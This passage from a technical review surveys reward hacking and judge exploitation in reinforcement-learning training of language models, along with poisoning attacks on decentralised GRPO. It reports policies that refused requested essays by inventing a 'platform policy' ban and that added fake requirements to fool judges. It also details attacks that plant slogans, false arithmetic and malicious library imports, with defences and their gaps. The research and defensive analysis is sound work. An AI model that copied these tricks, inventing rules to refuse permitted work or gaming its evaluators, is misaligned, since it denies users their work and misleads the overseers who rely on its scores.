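7. **Repeat the measurements during training.** The policy's propensities change, and a pattern that began with a low exposure may take over later.

Lyu and colleagues sampled each starting policy 4,000 times on each set of problems. If a pattern appears in none of those samples, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which would make its exposure at most 0.19 at 256 responses per step. Their audits took about 12 hours on a modest data-centre GPU, while their main training experiments took about 175 hours on a more powerful one.

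Some exploits may be too rare to find even with thousands of samples. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI, an open AI research group, tried to estimate how often a model would use such exploits. They started the model's reasoning with text that made exploits more likely, then corrected for how unlikely that text was. At the first checkpoint, they estimated a rate of about three in a billion, far below the roughly three in 10,000 that direct sampling found. The trend over several checkpoints was more informative, but they tested it on fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and the test was mostly whether the trend could distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

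The repeat measurements also need a gold checker, hidden tests or human labels to check at least a sample of the accepted responses independently of the judge. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record of prompts, responses and rewards cannot by itself reveal whether accepted answers are wrong, because the same verdicts would produce the same record either way. A sudden drop in response length is still a useful warning, but only because people know that a few words cannot solve the problem.

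If only a limited number of these checks are possible, it may be best to check groups in which the judge accepts few responses, since a wrongly accepted response gets the largest advantage there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested this on programming tasks with policies that were already cheating in about a quarter of their responses. On LeetCode problems, checking these groups first brought cheating close to zero in all three runs. Checking groups in random order used about twice as many checks and left cheating in 36% to 52% of responses. Both methods gave a detected cheat a much lower reward than an ordinary failure. When a detected cheat got only the reward for an ordinary failure, a similar method that checked the groups with the fewest acceptances still left cheating in 46% of responses.

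## LLM judges for answers with no reference solution

A gold checker can audit a judge's verdicts in mathematics, but nobody can write one for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice. For these tasks, the judge has no reference answer and has to score quality, which people often disagree about.

### How a judge's opinion becomes a reward

The simplest format is a single grade. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked judges for a whole number from 0 to 9. If every answer in a group got a 7, GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from, so they averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4.

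In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues compared each completion with the others in its group and used the share of comparisons it won as its reward. In a group of eight, a completion that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. If the judge compares each pair once, the mean reward is always 0.5, so it cannot be used to track whether the policy is improving. The rewards in a group of eight also can never all be equal, because 28 wins do not divide evenly among eight completions, so every group changes the policy. If the eight answers are equally good, the judge's irrelevant preferences determine the direction of the change. Training also took about six times as long as with single grades because of the extra comparisons.

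A rubric is a list of separate criteria with weights, often written for one particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

For a question about back pain, the criteria might be to name two exercises (weight 5), explain when to see a doctor (3) and avoid false claims (2). An answer with two exercises and no false claims, but nothing about seeing a doctor, scores 0.7.

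### Position, length and self-preference bias

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the judge biases that later work builds on, three of which matter most here.

Position bias means the order of the answers affects the judge's verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested for it by showing three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent for 76.2% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though near-ties and random sampling may explain some of these cases. Order-dependent verdicts are also less accurate. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference verdict on 47% to 51% of the pairs where order mattered, compared with 60% to 69% of the others.

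The position a judge prefers can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of summaries, the same model favoured the later answer in 273 of the 329 cases where order mattered.

A policy cannot control where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. If the training software shuffles the order, position bias acts as random noise. This noise slows learning, but the policy cannot learn to exploit it. Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of judge calls. On a network, the software should not take the order from the sender's message, because a malicious node could then put the completion it wants to promote in the position the judge favours.

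A judge with length bias scores longer answers higher even when they are no better. A policy can easily exploit this by writing more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy's answers to 500 medical prompts at eight points in training. For the same prompt, longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that require certain content to be present (a correlation of 0.525). Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The correlation is weaker evidence of length bias than a controlled test would be, because longer answers may contain more of the required content.

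A judge with self-preference bias favours its own answers. This bias is hard to separate from quality, because a model may prefer its own answers when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared judges' scores for their own responses with gold judgments of the same responses, and found some self-preference in pre-trained, post-trained and reasoning models. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task designed to remove differences in writing style and quality, and found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a selection. Among selections of matched quality, judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

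If self-preference comes from style, a policy would learn to write like its judge. In a swarm of different models, answers from the judge's own model family would then earn higher rewards and spread to the other nodes. If self-preference comes from authorship labels, a policy could learn to claim that the judge wrote the answer. None of these studies trained a policy to test either possibility.

### Training policies with copies of a gold judge

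Liu and colleagues studied the effects of training a policy for a long time against a judge of this kind. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as a gold-standard judge in place of human opinion. They had it grade about 164,000 examples, then used these to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the grade directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its grade, then trained further with GRPO.

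The small judges then supplied the rewards for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge graded each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

| Judge used in training | Grades from that judge | Grades from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | most policies reach 9, the maximum | severe decline by the end, later with larger judges |
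| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | high | similar decline |
| Reasoning, 1.7B | very high | less severe decline |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B | almost 9 | slow rise for 700 to 1,000 steps, then a rapid rise to very high grades |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B, not taught the gold judge's reasoning | high | decline, as with non-reasoning judges |

Testing the judges beforehand would not have shown which was better for training. On Liu and colleagues' scale of agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, the non-reasoning 14B judge scored 87.8 and the reasoning 4B judge scored 85.9. Yet only training with the 4B judge produced policies that the gold judge graded highly.

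### High grades for refusing to answer

The high grades did not mean the answers were good. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, a comment that the refusal was correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. In its reasoning, the gold judge treated the rule as real, and it gave the answer a 9.

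The judge's prompt already contained a warning to give very poor grades to answers crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote it several times to target this trick, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. GPT-4.1 gave the Llama policy a score of 89.6% for creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts, where GPT-4.1 itself scored 60.6%. To the user's request, this policy added invented requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real wishes.

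GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that the trick would work on another developer's model. The two Qwen policies also scored lower on Arena-Hard, and the detailed evidence of cheating is about Llama.

The trick seems to have worked on the gold judge because the training judge had learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained with judges that had not learned this reasoning used tricks that the gold judge marked down. A judge that copies another's reasoning probably also misses the same flaws, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also fools the original. High grades from both judges are then poor evidence of quality.

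Good reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. The 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens per verdict, and Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the reasoning judges and another 32 to train the policy. Versions that wrote less needed less compute but agreed less with the gold judge and led to worse policies. Under local evaluation, every node would need this extra compute.

### Rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

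Mahmoud and colleagues gave the judge much more specific instructions, with a separate rubric for each question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one set of runs and gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues' gold judge, in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no influence on training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

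| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical / science | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score: start, peak, step 450 | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

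By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning how to get credit for criteria it had not met. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed a similar rise in wrong credits. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits. Some of those may be the panel's mistakes, because in a separate test gpt-oss-120b agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did.

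Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the answers only implied, or accepted material that was on topic but not what the criterion required. A policy that learns to write vaguely relevant text could therefore earn undeserved credit from either judge.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

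Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the model it started from. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the answers without a rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| | Before training | After training |
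|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and 8.6% on things it should avoid. A rubric's author can list the symptoms an answer should mention but not every false statement it might make.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria: nine require particular content and one forbids errors. A short, accurate answer with five of the nine items scores 0.6, while a long answer with eight items and a serious error scores 0.8. If a group has four answers of each kind, the long ones get an advantage of 1 and the short ones −1, even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly. Having other nodes rescore the answers with the same rubric would not fix this.

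The researchers also developed a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the software measures how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's rubric scores, and with the weak judge it stopped narrowing around when those scores peaked. A node could calculate it from its own model. However, the gap tracks progress towards meeting the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric is poor. In the runs with the strong judge, it kept narrowing even though the panel came to prefer the original model when judging without the rubric.

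### How soon a policy finds a planted bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues isolated them by planting one known bias at a time. Their environment, CHERRL, adds two scores:

training reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a separate judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the gap between the two rewards had grown and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

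They also measured whether the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers. The last column compares the policy's final score on a benchmark for the same kind of task with that of a policy trained without the bonus.

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score, with / without bonus |
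|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 | 43.2 / 47.4 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | step 91 | 44.4 / 47.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 36.1 / 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 / 33.3 |

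The policy did not exploit the bonus in the other two settings, which rewarded blessing phrases on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these too rarely for training to reinforce them.

Self-praise did the most damage but took longest to appear, so a short trial run could miss it. The fixed format spread slowly even after the policy had found it. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. Changing the size of the bonus did not change the overall pattern, though the evidence comes from a single small policy and only six successful cases.

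Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent to look for exploitation in the training logs, without access to the separate bonus. It detected all six cases by comparing early answers with later ones, and was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at sampled steps separately, each missed three cases. A node's owner could run such an agent on the node's own logs.

### Whether stronger judges or finer rubrics solve the problem

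A stronger judge helps against ordinary judging mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept nearly all of its improvement on HealthBench, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini lost about a fifth of its gain. But gpt-oss-120b also gave a 9 for refusing to write an essay. The rubrics may partly explain the difference, since a refusal contains almost none of the content they require. Training time may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs ended after about 475 steps, while the gold judge's grades in Liu and colleagues' experiment began rising quickly only at step 700 or later.

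More detailed rubrics have worked less well. Liu and colleagues gave the 14B non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge. Agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still learned to exploit the 14B judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics already had about 26 criteria per prompt, and more criteria of the same kind would reward even longer answers. Criteria that penalise faults seem more useful. They carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, and the panel's majority verdicts with and without those rubrics agreed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% for the original rubrics. The questions also differed, so the balance of criteria may not be the only reason.

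Rubrics do not remove position bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that changing the order within the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. For gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge on average, the range was still 21% to 38%.

Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the training target keeps changing. This could make it harder for the policy to specialise in a few easy criteria, but a padded answer that meets most of the criteria would still score well whichever ones remain.

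A much simpler check would have caught the refusal trick. Both judges gave the Llama policy excellent grades, but anyone who read the reply would have seen that it didn't contain the requested essay.

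## Poisoned answers in decentralised GRPO

The policy that refused to write an essay needed hundreds of training steps to find a text its judges would reward. On an open network, another participant can write such a text and send it to everyone. Blagoev and colleagues tested this in *Hail to the Thief*, first released in November 2025. A revised version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL 2026, the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. Blagoev and Ersoy work at Gensyn.

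The experiments use local evaluation, so no node relies on a sender's score. Even so, one malicious node out of four caused the other three nodes' models to put a slogan in nearly all their answers. In separate runs, it caused them to get a sum wrong, to import an outside code library, and to write answers more than twice as long as before.

### Why a poisoned answer earns the full reward

The mathematics reward in these experiments is 1 if the correct answer appears between two tags and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the node runs the program and compares its output with the correct answer. Neither rule checks anything else in the completion.

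Suppose four nodes, one of them malicious, each write three completions for the same prompt, making a group of 12. The malicious node's completions all contain a slogan and end with the correct answer. Three of the nine honest completions are also correct. The checker gives the six correct completions a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, and each correct completion gets an advantage of 1. Half of the completions that the update makes more likely therefore contain the slogan, even though the checker made no mistake.

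Checking the answer reveals just as little about other kinds of text that come before it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested whether a reward based only on the outcome could be used to distinguish a faithful explanation of a decision from an unfaithful one. The reward led to the wrong choice 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

In ordinary training, a policy would almost never write the slogan by chance, so there would be nothing to reinforce. The malicious node supplies the examples itself. With three completions for each of 32 prompts, it adds 96 rewarded examples of the slogan per iteration. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs with a fallible judge, the policy learned some patterns from as few as two rewarded examples per step.

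The training software also gives the slogan full weight, however unlikely the receiving model is to write it. The formula that Blagoev and colleagues use multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, which is the receiving model's probability for that token divided by itself. This ratio is always 1, so a token that the model would hardly ever write counts as much as one that it writes often.

### Four attacks on small models

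The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights. For mathematics, the researchers trained the base version on GSM8K word problems. For programming, they trained the coding version on OpenMathInstruct, where the model solves mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and they repeated it with five random seeds. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of the honest models' completions that show the unwanted behaviour. For the attack on length, they counted tokens instead.

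| What the attacker wanted | Task and division of work | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| An inserted slogan | mathematics, horizontal | almost 100%, in as few as 40 iterations |
| False arithmetic (2 and 2 make 5) | mathematics, vertical | about 90% |
| An import from an outside library | programming, horizontal | over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | mathematics, vertical | more than double the length |

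The slogan, "All hail to the thief", is a harmless placeholder. To show that the wording hardly matters, Blagoev and colleagues also ran the attack with a nonsense phrase at the start of every sentence. For roughly the first 15 iterations, the honest models often wrote the slogan with a word or two wrong, before learning it exactly.

The attack's success rate for false arithmetic levelled off at about 90%, partly because the models sometimes wrote other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which the researchers counted as failures. In one example, an honest model wrote that 2 × 2 = 5, carried on as if it had written 4, and reached the correct total. The checker would give this completion the full reward, so the model's own answers could help the false equation persist. In the first version of the study, the attack had no significant effect on the models' performance on other problems. A node's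 owner who watched only the average reward would probably not notice the attack.

The library import had the lowest success rate, in part because many of the programs didn't need the library's functions. It may still be the most dangerous of the four, because the library can be harmless during training and its owner can change it after people have started using the trained models. A node also has to run a stranger's program to score it, a risk that Gensyn wanted to avoid in CodeZero. However, a program that imports a library can only produce the correct output if the library is available on the machine that runs it. A node that allowed only a fixed list of libraries would therefore give these programs a reward of 0 without needing a judge.

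The length attack used long but correct answers. People who later run the model need more time and computing power to generate such answers. When Blagoev and colleagues repeated this attack in horizontal training, the answers grew much longer still. The slogan and library-import attacks worked about equally well in both arrangements. The false-arithmetic attack needs vertical training, where the attacker can choose the problems, because few GSM8K problems involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

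The attack also succeeded on models with 3 billion weights. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model moves away from its starting version, gave hardly any protection at either strength tested, and it slowed ordinary learning.

### How much poison it takes

In horizontal training, the effect of the poisoned completions depends on how good the honest models are. The table continues the example of 12 completions, three of which are poisoned and correct.

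| Correct honest answers, out of 9 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Poisoned share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 27% |
| 9 | no signal | 25% |

The attack is strongest at the start of training, when honest models rarely succeed and poisoned answers are almost the only ones that earn a reward. Blagoev and colleagues calculated the effect for different levels of honest performance and found it was still strong when honest answers earned an average reward of 0.4.

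In the horizontal training experiments, the slogan rarely spread when one of the 12 completions in a group was poisoned, but it took hold within 20 iterations every time when three or six were. If no honest answer earns a reward, the combined push of the poisoned answers is √(p(1 − p)), where p is their share of the group. This is 0.28 for one poisoned answer, 0.43 for three and 0.5 for six, so a single poisoned answer would have more than half the maximum effect. The experiments show a much sharper difference, probably because honest models solve some of the problems, so when only one answer is poisoned, most of the rewarded text doesn't contain the slogan.

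In vertical training, the attacker writes whole groups. In the attack on arithmetic, half of each group earned the full reward and the other half earned nothing, which gave the poisoned answers an advantage of 1 throughout training, no matter how good the honest models became. If a quarter of the nodes are malicious, they write eight of the 32 groups in each iteration.

A network's own selection rules could raise the malicious share of groups. The controlled SAPO experiment, for example, dropped groups whose answers all received the same reward. A malicious group with half its answers right and half wrong would always pass such a filter. If 44% of honest groups were all right or all wrong, as Bay and Yearick calculated for one set of mathematics problems, the filter would raise the malicious share from 25% of all groups to about 37% of those that remained.

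An attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned completions, not the number of nodes. If every node contributed equally, one malicious node in a network of a thousand would supply only 0.1% of the completions, far below the 8% at which attacks rarely worked. But on a network that anyone can join, one person may be able to run many nodes.

### If the nodes do not have the answers

Blagoev and colleagues assume the attacker has the correct final answer and a worked solution for each problem. Most public datasets include both. If a dataset does not, the attacker could look for solutions online, ask the model being trained, or write some by hand. Withholding the reference answers from the nodes would therefore make the attack harder, but how much harder depends on how difficult the attacker finds the problems.

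An attacker who has to solve the problems will get some of them wrong. If the poisoned answers are right as often as the honest ones, their expected advantage is zero. On average, the slogan's share of the penalised answers then matches its share of the group, though a run could still drift towards the slogan by chance. The attacker gains from the rewards only if the poisoned answers are right more often than the honest ones.

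An attacker without the answer key can still easily get correct answers to school-level problems by using a strong model. Suppose the honest models are right half the time and the attacker's model is right 95% of the time. With three poisoned answers in a group of 12, the expected advantage of a poisoned answer is about 0.69, compared with about 0.77 if the attacker has the answer key. Hiding the answers therefore reduces the advantage by only about a tenth. The reduction would be much larger on problems that no available model can solve reliably, but the nodes would then depend on a central evaluator.

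### Checking whether the model could have written the text

In older kinds of decentralised training, where machines exchange gradients, operators can defend themselves by looking for updates that differ numerically from the rest. Blagoev and colleagues explain in a post on Gensyn's blog that those methods do not work on exchanged text. Discarding completions with unusual rewards would not help either, because early in training the few correct completions are the unusual ones, and the model needs them to learn.

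The first defence applies only when all nodes hold identical models. A node runs each received completion through its own model and checks each token's probability. This takes a single pass, which uses much less compute than generating the text. If the nodes are all set to choose each token from the ten most likely ones, a token that ranks 500th cannot have come from an honest node.

This check stopped two of the four attacks. It works well against text that the model would not have written. In the first version of the study, it detected every completion that contained the slogan, and an import from an unfamiliar library should stand out in the same way. But it caught only 21.5% of the completions with false arithmetic in that version. After "2 + 2 =", a small model may give 5 enough probability to pass. An honest model might write 5 there once in a hundred attempts and the attacker every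 time, but a check on single completions cannot detect that difference.

The check also cannot address length, because the attacker's long answers were the longest correct ones that the model in training produced.

A stricter version of the check, which Blagoev and colleagues did not build, would have nodes publish the random seed behind each completion and reproduce every calculation exactly. Other nodes could then confirm that the model had written the text, rather than only that it could have.

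When the models differ, text that is improbable for one may be another's normal style. Some training methods therefore reduce the weight of such text instead of rejecting it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of different models on each other's answers under a shared reward function. Qwen3-4B began with an average score of 0.635 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training alone with GRPO raised this to 0.717, but sharing answers with a stronger version of itself, without any correction, lowered it to 0.583. With their method, HACPO, it reached 0.755. One part of HACPO compares how probable an answer is for the receiving model with how probable it was for the sender, and gives less weight to answers that are unlikely for the receiver.

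This is not a defence against poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues do not present it as one. The comparison averages over all the tokens of an answer, so a short insertion makes little difference. If a slogan makes a 200-token answer a trillion times less likely, the averaged ratio falls only to about 0.87, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1 that the method typically allows for another model's text. The comparison also needs the sender's probabilities. A company that trains several of its own models can read them off directly, but on an open network the sender would have to report them and could lie.

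### Adding a judge to the rule

The second defence also works for networks of different models. Each node runs a frozen judge on the completions it receives and multiplies the two results:

reward = rule-based reward × judge's verdict

The judge outputs 1 if it accepts the completion and 0 if it rejects it, so a correct answer that it rejects gets no reward. It sees the problem and the completion but no reference answer. Under its prompt, the judge must check every sentence and calculation, and reject the completion if any is wrong, irrelevant or malicious. It writes a short criticism before answering yes or no. Blagoev and colleagues chose a yes-or-no verdict over a ranking because the honest models write mostly gibberish at first, so a poisoned answer would rank very high by comparison.

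With a judge of 14 billion weights, this defence stopped the slogan and the library import. The researchers had reported in their blog post about the first version that they could not get the judge to work on code, so the revised version is an improvement. The false arithmetic still spread, but the honest models unlearned it after about 50 iterations. The attack on length succeeded despite the judge.

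The honest models probably unlearned the false arithmetic by training on their own answers. In vertical training, a poisoned answer that gets past the judge still earns a positive advantage within the attacker's group. But when most poisoned answers fail, the honest nodes' own groups have more influence, and in those groups a false sum will often lead to a wrong final answer or a rejection by the judge.

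Every step in the long answers was relevant and correct, which gave the judge no good grounds to reject them. A token limit would cap the damage, but it has to suit the task, because a limit high enough for the hardest problems allows a lot of padding on the easy ones. These runs already had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the answers still more than doubled in length.

### How accurate the judge has to be

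Blagoev and colleagues also measured how often judges accept poisoned and honest answers outside training. The honest answers were good solutions from a standard dataset. The last column below applies these rates to the earlier group, with three poisoned and three honest correct answers.

| Evaluator | Accepts answers with the slogan | Accepts honest answers | Expected share of rewarded answers with the slogan |
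|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Rule + 14B judge, verdict only | 86% | 95% | 48% |
| Rule + 14B judge, step-by-step reasoning | 3.75% | 74.75% | 5% |

Without reasoning, the judge approves nearly all the poisoned answers as well as the honest ones. When the same model writes out a criticism first, it rejects more than 96% of the poisoned answers. Step-by-step reasoning made judges worse on Zhao and colleagues' empty answers to easy mathematics problems, so the benefit may depend on what the judge has to find. An irrelevant sentence is easy to notice when the prompt asks for a comment on each sentence.

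A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, did worse, accepting 37% of the answers with the slogan. Even if it accepted every honest answer, about 27% of the rewarded answers in the example would contain the slogan.

A poisoned answer in a shared group is reinforced only if the evaluator accepts it more often than the other answers, both right and wrong, as with the exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied. If the honest models solve a third of the problems, the 14B judge with reasoning accepts about 25% of all their answers. It accepts only 3.75% of the poisoned answers, so training pushes the model away from the slogan. Under the same assumption, the 32B judge accepts at most 33% of the honest answers and 37% of the poisoned ones, so the slogan can still spread until the honest models improve.

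This also means that even a good judge gives little protection at the start of training. If the honest models solve only 2% of the problems then, the stricter judge accepts about 1.5% of their answers, less than half the rate at which it accepts poisoned ones. A network could avoid this period by training the models on correct solutions before letting them exchange answers with unknown participants.

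The defence also depends on how the judge generates its verdict. Always choosing the most likely next token worked very badly, while sampling from too wide a range of tokens let many poisoned answers through by chance. The researchers chose to sample from the ten most likely tokens. A node that runs the same judge with other settings may have a much weaker defence than the table shows.

### What the judge costs honest learning

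The rule already gives wrong answers no reward, so the judge's false rejections of correct answers shrink the average reward gap between the two by about a quarter. In the first version of the study, which used an 8-billion-parameter judge, the researchers reported that the defence made learning less efficient.

False rejections do more harm on problems that the models have already mastered, where the rule alone would produce no update. If all 12 answers in a group are correct and the judge's verdicts are independent, the judge would accept all of them only about 3% of the time. In a typical group it rejects three, and each of those correct answers gets an advantage of −1.73. If the judge tends to reject a particular style, such as solutions that skip steps, the policy will learn to avoid that style. The revised prompt seems meant to limit this, because it tells the judge to tolerate brief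 explanations and spelling mistakes.

False rejections could also be more common on harder tasks than on these word problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge without reference answers rejected 49% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. A strict reward model in the same survey accepted only 2% of deliberately corrupted answers but also rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

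One possible change is to remove rejected completions from the group instead of giving them a reward of 0. The model would then lose a wrongly rejected answer as an example, but it would not learn to avoid that answer. However, it would not learn to avoid the slogan either, which matters once the honest models have begun to write it themselves.

The judge also increases the computing power each participant needs. It has more than nine times as many weights as the models in these experiments. With four nodes and 384 completions per iteration, each node receives 288 completions from others and has to generate a written criticism of each one. A volunteer whose graphics card can barely train a small model may be unable to run such a judge.

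### Why the models could not judge for themselves

Judging would take far fewer resources if each node used the model it was training. Blagoev and colleagues tried this, and it performed poorly. The training signal didn't identify malicious completions, so no reward depended on catching them, and accepting everything earned the most reward. Such a judge would also change along with the policy. A model that has started to write the slogan in most of its answers is unlikely to flag it in another node's.

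They also had the models criticise and rewrite incoming completions before learning from them. The models sometimes removed the unwanted text, but at other times they copied it and then trained on it.

Ideally, each token would have its own reward, so that a model could learn from a sound solution without learning the slogan at the top of it. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this for future work, but it requires an evaluator that can assess a solution token by token, and a model that could do this would already be good at the task.

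### Attackers who adapt

In all these tests, the attackers used the same kind of text whatever the defence. Blagoev and colleagues point out that judges are open to jailbreaks, phrases that make a model ignore its instructions, but leave such attacks to later work. The acceptance rate of 3.75% therefore applies to attackers who do not try to get past the judge.

The earlier cases give good reason to expect a higher success rate from attackers who test their completions against the judge. Judges have accepted a colon as a solution to a mathematics problem and an invented rule as an excuse for not writing an essay. The policies that exploited those judges had no information about them except the rewards. An attacker on an open network has a copy of the frozen judge and can privately test any number of texts on it before sending one. Because the judge is fixed, both defenders and attackers can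 measure its errors. However, a poisoned completion must also satisfy the rule, so a colon alone would earn nothing here.

A harder case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text shows no visible sign of it. In the first version of the study, the researchers planned to extend their attacks to subliminal learning and thought such attacks would be virtually impossible to defend against. A judge that checks the text for irrelevant or false statements would find none.

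### What local evaluation removes

Local evaluation completely stops false scores from a sender if the receiving node has reference answers from a source it trusts. A wrong answer then earns 0 on every honest node, so the attacker has to supply correct answers, which requires an answer key or a capable model. This protection is incomplete in SAPO, where the sender can also supply the answer key.

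Local evaluation does not restrict what a completion can contain besides a correct answer. In these experiments, all three honest nodes checked the poisoned completions independently and gave them the full reward. More honest nodes would have given the same reward, so they would help only by diluting the poison. If one malicious node writes a twelfth of the completions instead of a quarter, the slogan rarely spreads, but each poisoned answer still passes every check.

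Some of the remaining weaknesses have little to do with the evaluator. Assigning prompts to nodes at random would stop an attacker from choosing the problems that the arithmetic attack relies on. Having several nodes contribute to every group would stop an attacker from writing the failed answers that make its other answers look good by comparison. The slogan and library-import attacks would still work under both restrictions. To stop them, a node needs an evaluator that checks the whole text, or some assurance that the text came from the model that was supposed to write it.

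## INTELLECT-2: checking the work of untrusted machines

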